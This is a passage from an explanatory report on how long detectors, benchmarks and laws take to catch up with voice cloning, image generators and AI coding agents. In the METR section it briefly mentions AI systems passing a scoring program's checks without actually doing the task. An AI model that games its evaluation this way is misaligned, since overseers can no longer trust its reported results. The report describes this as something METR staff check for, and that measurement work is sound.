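The 1.9 reflects their assumptions that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as flagging a real person, since (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9. At the fixed threshold, the winner accepted every fake and had a cost of 1.0. Its scores separated real clips from fake ones but were on the wrong scale. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2026) later showed that a simple conversion largely fixes this.

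ASVspoof 5 included XTTS, which, like VALL-E, uses a language model to clone a voice from a short sample. If XTTS represents that generation of cloning systems, the effective lag for three-second cloning is 19 months, from VALL-E's first demonstration in January 2023 to ASVspoof 5 in August 2024.

New fakes were not always the hardest to detect. Teams restricted to the official data had the most trouble with MaryTTS, which uses the older method of joining snippets of recordings. Teams with large pre-trained models found MaryTTS easy to detect and had the most trouble with YourTTS.

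The organisers then asked the second division's five best teams to run their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Their EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5. On older ASVspoof data and on a set of celebrity fakes from the internet, every result but one was above 10%. That includes the results on fakes from 2015, where all four did worse than that year's best team, so detectors can fail on older fakes as well as newer ones.

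### VoxENES 2026

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten more recent generators. Seven of the generators were text-to-speech systems, all released or updated in 2025. The other three were voice converters, the oldest from 2023.

The best of the eight detectors had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98%. Four had EERs of 47% or higher, which is close to or worse than guessing (the paper's text gives the number as five, but its results table shows four). Every detector had an EER of at least 41% on the voice converter Seed-VC.

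These figures aren't directly comparable with most contest results, because Sharma and Wang deliberately gave the detectors no matching training data, while teams received it in every contest except the 2021 one. They adapted one of the eight detectors from a speaker recognition model. Most of the fakes are processed copies, with added noise, compression or a change of speed, but the dataset's tally lists no processed copies of the genuine speech, so a detector might react to the processing instead of the voice. Oddly, white noise improved the best detector's EER to between 17% and 18%, while MP3 compression worsened it to 48.4%.

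The unprocessed clips give a cleaner comparison, but the results are much the same. The best detector had an equal error rate of 26.7% on these clips, and four of the eight detectors were above 50%.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

King considers fakes made with methods missing from a detector's training data a fundamental problem of the field. In training, a detector learns whatever separates the human clips from the fake ones, which is often a faint trace of one component of the speech generator. A vocoder, for instance, can leave small irregularities in the sound. A codec-based system leaves different traces, so a detector tuned to vocoders may miss its fakes.

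During training, accidental differences between the sets of real and fake speech, such as the silences in the 2019 data, help a detector as much as actual signs of synthesis do, but they don't help at all afterwards. The boundary between real and fake speech is also getting less clear. Wang and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that real speech compressed with a neural codec can carry marks similar to those in fakes.

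Newer training data does help. The same paper reports results for one detector design trained on different ASVspoof collections and tested on 14 sets of recordings. The EER over all the sets together was 25.95% with the 2015 data, 21.84% with the 2019 data, and 15.20% with the ASVspoof 5 data. Combining the newest and oldest collections gave the best result, 12.65%, and adding the 2019 data to those two made it slightly worse. Newer fakes aren't the only reason for the improvement, since the ASVspoof 5 training set also has 400 speakers, compared with 20 in the 2019 set.

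Training a detector on fakes from the type of generator it will face also helps. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study, Codecfake, in which training on codec-based fakes cut the average EER by 41.4% compared with training on vocoder fakes. Singh and colleagues work for a company that sells detection, but they did not produce this result.

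Nearly all the leading entries in ASVspoof 5's second division used large pre-trained speech models. These models are trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech before any fakes, which presumably makes them less dependent on the quirks of one dataset. Neither pre-training nor training on ASVspoof 5 data is reliable on its own. Two of the detectors in VoxENES 2026 were trained on that data. One was the best of the eight, at 28.98%, but the other, which did use a pre-trained speech model, scored 51.53%.

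### The robocall ruling and the voice laws

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, released a ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already banned most calls that used an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient had agreed to them. The ruling took effect immediately, 18 days after the calls.

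The FCC could move so fast because Congress had passed the necessary law 33 years earlier, with wording broad enough to cover a technology that nobody had in mind. It also had a head start because it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. Later in 2024, it fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under another existing rule, which bans falsifying caller ID. But because the law is about phone calls, the ruling doesn't cover a cloned voice in a song or an online advertisement.

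Tennessee, home of much of the US music industry, dealt with that gap by passing a statute. Legislators introduced the ELVIS Act in January 2024, the governor signed it in March, and it took effect on 1 July. The act protects a person's voice against unauthorised imitation, and it can also make suppliers liable for tools whose main purpose is to produce such imitations. Two months is quick for a new law, but the legislators were amending a 1984 statute that already protected people's names and likenesses.

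A national equivalent has been much slower. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a right to control digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. A group of senators circulated a draft in October 2023 and introduced the bill in July 2024. It expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025, and its sponsors introduced a new version in April. By then cheap cloning had been available for 27 months. Because the bill had still not been adopted, the lag is at least that long, and survival analysis would treat it as censored.

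The FCC's 18 days run from a public scandal to a new reading of an old law, while the bill's 27 months run from a new capability to a new law. Measured from the same starting point as the bill, January 2023, when the capability became cheap to use, the FCC ruling took 13 months.

### The lags

The table counts in whole months and dates each contest by when it was presented or when its results were published. The first three effective lags all end with the same contest, so they fall from 31 months to 10 because they start later, which isn't evidence that testers got faster. The figure for VoxENES 2026 is calculated from years alone, so it could be almost a year too high or too low.

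| Capability date | Response | Kind of lag | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, first demonstration (September 2016) | First ASVspoof contest (September 2015) | Nominal | −12 |
| WaveNet, first demonstration (September 2016) | ASVspoof 2019 (April 2019) | Effective | 31 |
| Tacotron 2, first demonstration (December 2017) | ASVspoof 2019 (April 2019) | Effective | 16 |
| Cloning of unseen speakers, first demonstration (June 2018) | ASVspoof 2019 (April 2019) | Effective | 10 |
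| Three-second cloning, first demonstration (January 2023) | ASVspoof 5 (August 2024) | Effective | 19 |
| Text-to-speech systems of 2025, public access | VoxENES 2026 (2026) | Effective | about 12 |
| Cloning, cheap use (January 2023) | FCC ruling takes effect (February 2024) | Policy | 13 |
| Cloning, cheap use (January 2023) | ELVIS Act proposed (January 2024) | Policy | 12 |
| Cloning, cheap use (January 2023) | ELVIS Act adopted (March 2024) | Policy | 14 |
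| Cloning, cheap use (January 2023) | ELVIS Act takes effect (July 2024) | Policy | 18 |
| Cloning, cheap use (January 2023) | NO FAKES Act proposed as a bill (July 2024) | Policy | 18 |
| Cloning, cheap use (January 2023) | NO FAKES Act adopted (not by April 2025) | Policy | at least 27 |

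## Generated images

Until about 2021, the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), and since 2022 most have been diffusion models. By the end of 2019, researchers had a detector that worked on many GANs, but similar detectors later mistook nearly all diffusion images for photographs.

### Adversarial networks and face swaps

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One produces images from random numbers, and the other learns to distinguish them from photographs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in June 2014, and its first pictures were small and blurry. It did not produce photorealistic faces until October 2017, when researchers at the chip company Nvidia demonstrated ProGAN, which learns coarse shapes before finer detail. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial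 Networks* introduced Nvidia's StyleGAN in December 2018.

Face swapping became available to the public separately, in January 2018, when a free program called FakeApp let anyone with a good graphics card do it. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in, and the news site Motherboard reported on them that December.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton et al., 2020) describes the usual technique for swapping faces. An encoder network compresses any face into a summary of features such as pose and lighting. A separate decoder for each person turns such a summary back into that person's face. To put Ann's face on Beth, the user runs frames of Beth through the encoder and then Ann's decoder. Training for one pair of people takes about a day on one graphics processor.

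### Tests for the first wave

FaceForensics, a large public collection of manipulated face videos, appeared in March 2018, two months after FakeApp. But its manipulated videos were all made with Face2Face, an older technique that transfers one person's expressions to another. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) added deepfakes and a hidden test set in January 2019. The nominal lag for face swaps is therefore two months, and the effective lag is 12 months. Counting UADFV, a much smaller collection with 49 fake videos that came out during 2018, would shorten the effective lag by some months.

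Facebook and its partners then organised the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which opened in December 2019 with $1 million in prizes. The training data came from paid actors who had agreed to have their faces manipulated, and the organisers used eight methods to make more than 100,000 fakes. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public test set was 82.56% accurate. The organisers chose the winners using 10,000 hidden videos, some from the internet. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had a model that was 65.18% accurate on those videos, and none of the 2,114 participants reached 70%.

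The rankings changed too. Seferbekov had been fourth on the public set, and the runner-up had been 37th. The hidden videos were difficult because they had extra distortions as well as unfamiliar fakes. Despite the low score, Dolhansky and colleagues argued that a model trained only on the contest's data could help analysts with real deepfakes.

The first broad test of detectors for images that a network generates from scratch came in December 2019. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half from ProGAN. They tested it on 11 generators, ten of which were not in its training data. They measured average precision, which shows how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%.

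The detector scored 98.5% on StyleGAN and 88.2% on BigGAN. Blurring and compressing some of the training images raised the BigGAN score from 72.2% to 88.2%, but lowered the score on face swaps from 98.2% to 66.3%. Wang and colleagues suggested that these generators shared flaws, perhaps because all of them build an image by repeatedly enlarging a smaller one.

Other researchers had already built detectors for single networks, so the 26 months from ProGAN to this test are how long it took for a broad test to appear. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tried several detectors on unfamiliar generators and altered images, and concluded that they weren't yet robust enough for use.

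### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to pictures and teach a network to remove it. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, and in most products a written description guides the result. Researchers had shown good results by 2020, but the wider public noticed in 2022. OpenAI demonstrated DALL-E 2 that April and at first admitted only selected users. In August the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, and from its release anyone could download it and run it cheaply on a good home computer.

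A public test for generated images had existed since December 2019, so the nominal lag is −28 months for DALL-E 2 and −32 months for Stable Diffusion. Coverage of both models followed in October 2022, when the paper *DE-FAKE* tested detectors on their images, six months after DALL-E 2's demonstration and two months after Stable Diffusion's release.

A month later, *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) reported a harder test, in which four detectors trained only on ProGAN images were tried on 12 generators. The best of the four was 99.9% accurate on ProGAN and 98.1% on StyleGAN2, but only 62.1% on Stable Diffusion and 51.9% on DALL-E 2. The test weighted real and fake images equally, so guessing would give about 50%. Resizing and compressing the images, as social networks do, lowered the last two figures to 58.1% and 50.0%.

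### Why the old detectors failed

Corvi and colleagues looked for the traces that generators leave in images. They removed the visible content from 1,000 images per generator, averaged what was left, and computed its frequency spectrum, where a regular pattern in the pixels appears as a bright peak. All the GANs had strong peaks. Stable Diffusion had peaks too, but DALL-E 2's were much weaker, which fits the detectors' poor results on its images.

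Part of the failure was a badly placed threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real image. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and chance is 50%. On compressed Stable Diffusion images, the best detector had an AUC of 93.7%, but its accuracy was only 58.1%. It usually scored fakes higher than real images, but most fakes still scored too low to be labeled fake. When Corvi and colleagues combined this detector with a copy trained on diffusion images and reset the threshold using two real and two fake images per generator, average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy on DALL-E 2 images was still only 66.9%.

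Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) explained this pattern of errors in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. A detector of the kind that Wang and colleagues had built accepted more than 99% of real images but caught only 3% to 5% of the fakes from two diffusion models and the first DALL-E. Its average accuracy was about 52%, close to chance, because it called nearly every image real. In training, it had learned to look for GAN traces and to label any image without them "real", which Ojha and colleagues therefore call a sink class.

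One way to detect fakes from unfamiliar generators is to compare images using CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a new image gets the label, real or fake, of the stored example with the most similar numbers. With stored fakes from the generator ProGAN alone, this method was about 26 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar diffusion models and similar generators than an older detector, a network trained to separate real images from fake ones.

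*GenImage* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2023), released in June 2023, is a benchmark with 1.35 million fake images from eight generators, seven of them diffusion models. A plain classifier trained and tested on the same generator was at least 98.5% accurate for every generator. When trained on one version of Stable Diffusion, it scored 99.7% on the next version but 54.9% on Midjourney, a commercial service. Midjourney's version 5 had come out in March, so the effective lag was three months. The detector design from 2019 did worse overall than the plain classifier, even after retraining.

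File formats inflated the scores of some image detectors. Cameras usually save JPEG files, while generators often produce PNG files, which lack JPEG's compression marks. *RIGID* (2024) cites an earlier finding that one detector, DIRE, owed its excellent scores to learning this difference. The silences in the 2019 speech data had inflated voice detectors' scores in much the same way.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

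All of these image tests used fakes that researchers had generated for the purpose. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses what people were sharing in 2024, collected from social media and TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used by journalists and later by the general public. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

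Seven people labelled the material. They looked for the original source, read professional fact-checks, and examined each item for signs of generation, such as impossible anatomy. They left out items they couldn't settle. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the collection and disagreed with the first label on 9% of the images, though never about whether a clear "real" should be a clear "fake".

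The image detectors, which the researchers ran without retraining, did hardly better than chance:

| Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

UFD, the CLIP-based detector from Ojha and colleagues, was the fix for the second wave, but within two years it had stopped working on circulating images. Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of image detectors fell by an average of 45%. That percentage understates the loss, because a detector with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. The AUC of video and audio detectors fell by about as much.

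The best commercial image detector was 82% accurate, while the researchers estimate that trained human analysts are at least 90% accurate. The detector was almost always right when it called an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Retraining helped the open image detectors only a little, probably because there were so few training images.

The collection is harder for detectors than a random sample of images from the internet, since people tend to submit what they can't judge themselves. It also includes only images with realistic faces, so it leaves out invented disasters and altered street scenes. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how detectors handle doubtful pictures of people, but not to their error rate on everything a website's users upload.

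### Results in 2026

The best contest result since then is much better. In *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested entries on images from generators released between 2022 and 2026, and left most of the strongest generators out of the official training data. They distorted half the test images with up to five operations each, including attacks meant to erase watermarks. The winning team's detector had an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. One of the generators, Google's Nano Banana 2, had been public for only about two months when the results appeared in April.

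The winners had gathered millions of extra training images, some from commercial generators. Their result therefore shows what a well-funded team can do when it keeps its data current, but it is little evidence of how well a detector works when nobody has updated it.

Two members of that team then helped build a test on which other detectors did badly. In October, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false news, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Some of the edits are small. In one, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared.

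Ten detectors that examine only the image averaged 58.0% accuracy on this set, counting real and fake images equally. One of them scored 60.6%, after averaging 95.0% on eight earlier benchmarks. The winning contest entry was not among the ten. General-purpose AI models that can read images averaged 73.1%, and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest at 79.2%. These models can use knowledge of events as well as traces in the pixels. One labeled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, partly because the sign had survived the blaze.

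The models also relied on the text around a picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a crop of the image. Gemini caught 78% of these fakes when shown the posts and 60% when shown the crops.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in November on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most of the 15 detectors it tested as released were close to 50% accurate. AIDE, a detector from 2025, is another example of the sink class, because it labeled almost every image as real. It accepted 99.3% of the real images and caught 0.1% of the fakes.

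Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the new images. Their own design came first, at 88.5%. Wang and colleagues' 2019 design rose from 52.8% to 84.8% and finished fourth of 17, ahead of most newer ones. These results suggest that recent training images matter more than a recent design. But the training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so the 88.5% doesn't measure how well the detector would do on images from other generators.

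Older benchmarks can hide how far detectors lag behind new image generators. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), a detector trained only on ProGAN images reaches 97.3% on the benchmark from Ojha and colleagues, which leaves little room for improvement. Frequent small updates to detectors may help more than another high score on a benchmark like this. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a system for making such updates with at most 305 images from each new generator.

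### Provenance records and watermarks

A developer can avoid the wait for a detector by marking images as the generator produces them. One way is to attach a record of each file's origin, called a provenance record. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The coalition published version 1.0 of its specification in January 2022, three months before DALL-E 2.

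The generator writes a record that names the tool and may list later edits. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. A checking program recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the hashes won't match.

OpenAI began attaching C2PA provenance records to DALL-E 3 images in February 2024, about four months after the model reached paying ChatGPT users. The record is stored in the image file, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites remove it when an image is uploaded.

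A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google DeepMind released SynthID for images in August 2023. One neural network makes slight changes to the pixels that people can't see, and another is trained to find them, even after moderate cropping or compression. (Google also has a version for text, which works differently.)

Both tools can work from the day a generator launches if they ship with it, but they miss every generator whose developer doesn't take part. Open models are the hardest case. Stable Diffusion's original code added an invisible watermark, but users could switch it off by editing the code. If 60% of fakes come from generators that add marks and 80% of those marks survive sharing, a detector that reads every surviving mark catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the fakes. A missing mark therefore isn't evidence that a picture is genuine. Cameras that sign their photographs help show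 which pictures are genuine, but most existing photographs have no such signature.

### Laws on deepfakes and labels

The first American laws on generated images dealt with sexual images and elections. After reports of face-swap pornography, Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover faked ones, effective July 2019. It could do this by amending an existing statute, as Tennessee later did with its voice law.

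Texas made it a crime from September 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or sway the result. No single fake prompted that law. In October 2019, California passed two laws that took effect in January 2020. One let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, and the other restricted deceptive recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election. California passed the election law after a video of Nancy Pelosi spread widely in May 2019. Someone had slowed down her speech to make her sound drunk, using ordinary editing software rather than deepfake technology.

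In China, the face-swap app ZAO became a sensation in August 2019 and caused an outcry over its claim to users' photographs. That November, regulators issued a first labelling rule for AI-made audio and video. In January 2022, seven months before Stable Diffusion's release, they responded to the first wave by proposing broader "deep synthesis" rules, which require visible labels on content that could mislead the public. These rules took effect in January 2023, five months after the release. Further rules, not prompted by any single event, took effect in September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

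Laws against fake nudes took much longer. DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes, went on sale in June 2019. Its developer withdrew it within days, but copies and imitations spread. In October 2023 pupils at schools in Texas and New Jersey were found to have made fake nudes of classmates, and some of the girls campaigned for a federal law. Senators introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law made publishing such images a crime immediately and gave websites until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

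The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 16 months before Stable Diffusion's release, and the draft already required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew attention to generative AI, legislators added a requirement that developers put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images, video and text. Both requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

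Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. EU legislators added a ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to an amendment of the AI Act that was already under discussion. The amendment entered into force in July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, according to a European Commission announcement that month.

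The ban came 90 months after DeepNude. The first 79 of those months passed before the Grok scandal, which moved legislators to act, and the ban followed 11 months later. Counting only those 11 months makes legislators look faster than they were, because there had been earlier scandals, and measuring from the last scandal before a law always gives the shortest lag.

### The lags

The lags in both tables are differences between calendar months. In the first table, the lags to coverage are shorter in the second wave, but coverage means only that someone tested detectors on the new images. The detectors often failed those tests.

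| Capability date | Test | Kind of lag | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANs, first demonstration (June 2014) | Wang and colleagues (December 2019) | Nominal | 66 |
| Photorealistic faces, first demonstration (October 2017) | Wang and colleagues (December 2019) | Nominal | 26 |
| StyleGAN, first demonstration (December 2018) | Wang and colleagues (December 2019) | Effective | 12 |
| Face swaps, public access (January 2018) | FaceForensics (March 2018) | Nominal | 2 |
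| Face swaps, public access (January 2018) | Rössler and colleagues (January 2019) | Effective | 12 |
| DALL-E 2, first demonstration (April 2022) | Wang and colleagues (December 2019) | Nominal | −28 |
| DALL-E 2, first demonstration (April 2022) | *DE-FAKE* (October 2022) | Effective | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion, public access (August 2022) | Wang and colleagues (December 2019) | Nominal | −32 |
| Stable Diffusion, public access (August 2022) | *DE-FAKE* (October 2022) | Effective | 2 |
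| Midjourney 5, public access (March 2023) | Zhu and colleagues (June 2023) | Effective | 3 |
| Nano Banana 2, public access (February 2026) | Gushchin and colleagues (April 2026) | Effective | 2 |

The second table measures each rule from public access to the capability and from the event that prompted it.

| Rule and policy date | Months from capability | Months from event |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's intimate-image law takes effect (July 2019) | 18 (face swaps, January 2018) | 19 (press reports, December 2017) |
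| Texas election law takes effect (September 2019) | 20 (face swaps, January 2018) | no single event |
| California's laws take effect (January 2020) | 24 (face swaps, January 2018) | 8 (Pelosi video, May 2019; election law only) |
| China's deep synthesis rules take effect (January 2023) | 60 (face swaps, January 2018) | 41 (ZAO, August 2019) |
| China's labelling rules take effect (September 2025) | 37 (Stable Diffusion, August 2022) | no single event |
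| TAKE IT DOWN Act adopted, criminal ban takes effect (May 2025) | 71 (DeepNude, June 2019) | 19 (school cases, October 2023) |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty takes effect (May 2026) | 83 (DeepNude, June 2019) | 31 (school cases, October 2023) |
| EU labelling duties take effect (August 2026) | 48 (Stable Diffusion, August 2022) | 45 (ChatGPT, November 2022; machine-readable marks only) |
| EU nudification ban takes effect (December 2026) | 90 (DeepNude, June 2019) | 11 (Grok, January 2026) |

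## Computer code and software agents

Computer code is easier to test than fake voices or pictures, because a computer can run the program and compare its output with the right answer. Developers can therefore publish a score on the day they release a model, and tests of code have mostly come on time. It has been harder to keep the tests difficult enough and to make them resemble a programmer's job.

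### Codex and HumanEval

On 29 June 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Eight days later, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI posted *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex and a benchmark for it, HumanEval. The nominal lag between capability and evaluation is zero if the paper counts as the first demonstration, and eight days if the preview does.

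Codex is a better starting point than TabNine, which had offered code completion by a smaller language model since 2019, because Codex could often write a whole working function from a description in English. APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, had already come out in May 2021.

HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the opening lines of a short Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes all of about eight automated checks. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the public code that Codex was trained on already contained solutions to many existing problems.

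A model can give a different answer each time, so the benchmark's main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. The tester generates *n* attempts, counts the number *c* that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If three of ten attempts pass, then pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and about 70% with 100. GPT-3 solved none with one attempt. A programmer who can't tell which of 100 answers is right gets little from the higher figure.

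HumanEval leaves out most of a programmer's work. It tests only standalone functions, so the model never has to work within a large program, and the score doesn't measure whether the code is secure or easy to maintain. It also has few tests for each function, so some incorrect code passes. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) increased the number of tests about 80-fold, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

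### Insecure suggestions

The first broad security test came two months after Copilot's preview. In August 2021 Pearce and colleagues posted *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, for which they gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each chosen because a careless programmer might complete it in a dangerous way. Copilot produced 1,689 completed programs, and about 40% had a security weakness. (The Codex paper had already included a small check of encryption settings.)

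An insecure suggestion does harm only if a programmer accepts it. Two experiments in 2022 studied that step and reached different conclusions. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues gave students a single task in C and found only a small difference in security. The 40% figure therefore measures Copilot's suggestions under deliberately risky conditions, and finished software could be more or less secure.

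### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and must change the code to fix it. SWE-bench then runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and those that already passed and should still pass.

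The best model when the coding benchmark SWE-bench was released, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of its tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that programmers had checked for clear instructions and fair scoring. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% on it that October, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80.8% in February 2026.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified the same month. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that a strong model often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct answers. They also found signs that models had seen the official fixes in training. Anthropic was still using the benchmark in April, when it reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected organisations.

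AI-written code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be unacceptable. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that maintainers of the software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench.

The 28 months between Copilot's preview and SWE-bench overstate the lag, because Copilot in 2021 suggested a few lines at a time and couldn't have attempted these repairs. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition demonstrated Devin, which it promoted as an AI software engineer that could plan and carry out a job alone. SWE-bench was already five months old, and Cognition's announcement included Devin's score of 13.86% on part of it. For this kind of agent, the nominal lag is minus five months and the effective lag is zero.

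### Hacking exercises

The first tests of hacking ability mainly measured whether models would cooperate. In the first round of Meta's CyberSecEval, from December 2023, seven models suggested insecure code about 30% of the time and agreed to help with about half of the requested attacks. The rate of agreement is a poor measure of danger, because a model that agrees to help may not give useful help.

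Cybench, which researchers at Stanford released in August 2024, tests ability more directly. Its 40 exercises come from professional contests in which teams break into practice systems. The first human team to solve each exercise took between two minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the exercise. The best model solved 17.5% without hints, and no model finished an exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. InterCode-CTF, an easier set from 2023, used exercises from a contest for school pupils.

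Cybench was a hard test for about 18 months. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly every exercise when given 30 tries at each.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Cybench's solving times show how far a model can get in terms of human effort. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, March 2025) uses human working time as the basis of a more general measure, the 50% time horizon. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

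METR began with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Experienced programmers attempted most of the tasks while being timed, making over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. METR combines the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.

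The AI system then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first use a small practice set to choose suitable scaffolding, then run the system six times on each task in the main set. They also look for runs in which the system passed the scoring program's checks without doing the task.

Next, a curve relates success to task length. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then the curve is

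ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α is higher for a more capable system and β is how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For an invented system with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, that comes to 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same system has an 86% chance on an eight-minute task and a 14% chance on one of about eight and a half hours. Its 80% horizon is only 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real systems, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons.

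AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. The system's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on every one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of 90-minute to three-hour tasks and always failed at another third.

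### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line on a scale where each step up is a doubling, which means that the horizon had grown exponentially. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (METR, 2025) estimated that the time horizon of leading AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

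In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and retested 14 of the models. It published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

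| Published | Models released | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 170 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | original 170 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | enlarged 228 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | original 170 | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | enlarged 228 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
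| November 2026 | recent models | new set with much longer tasks | about 3.6 months |

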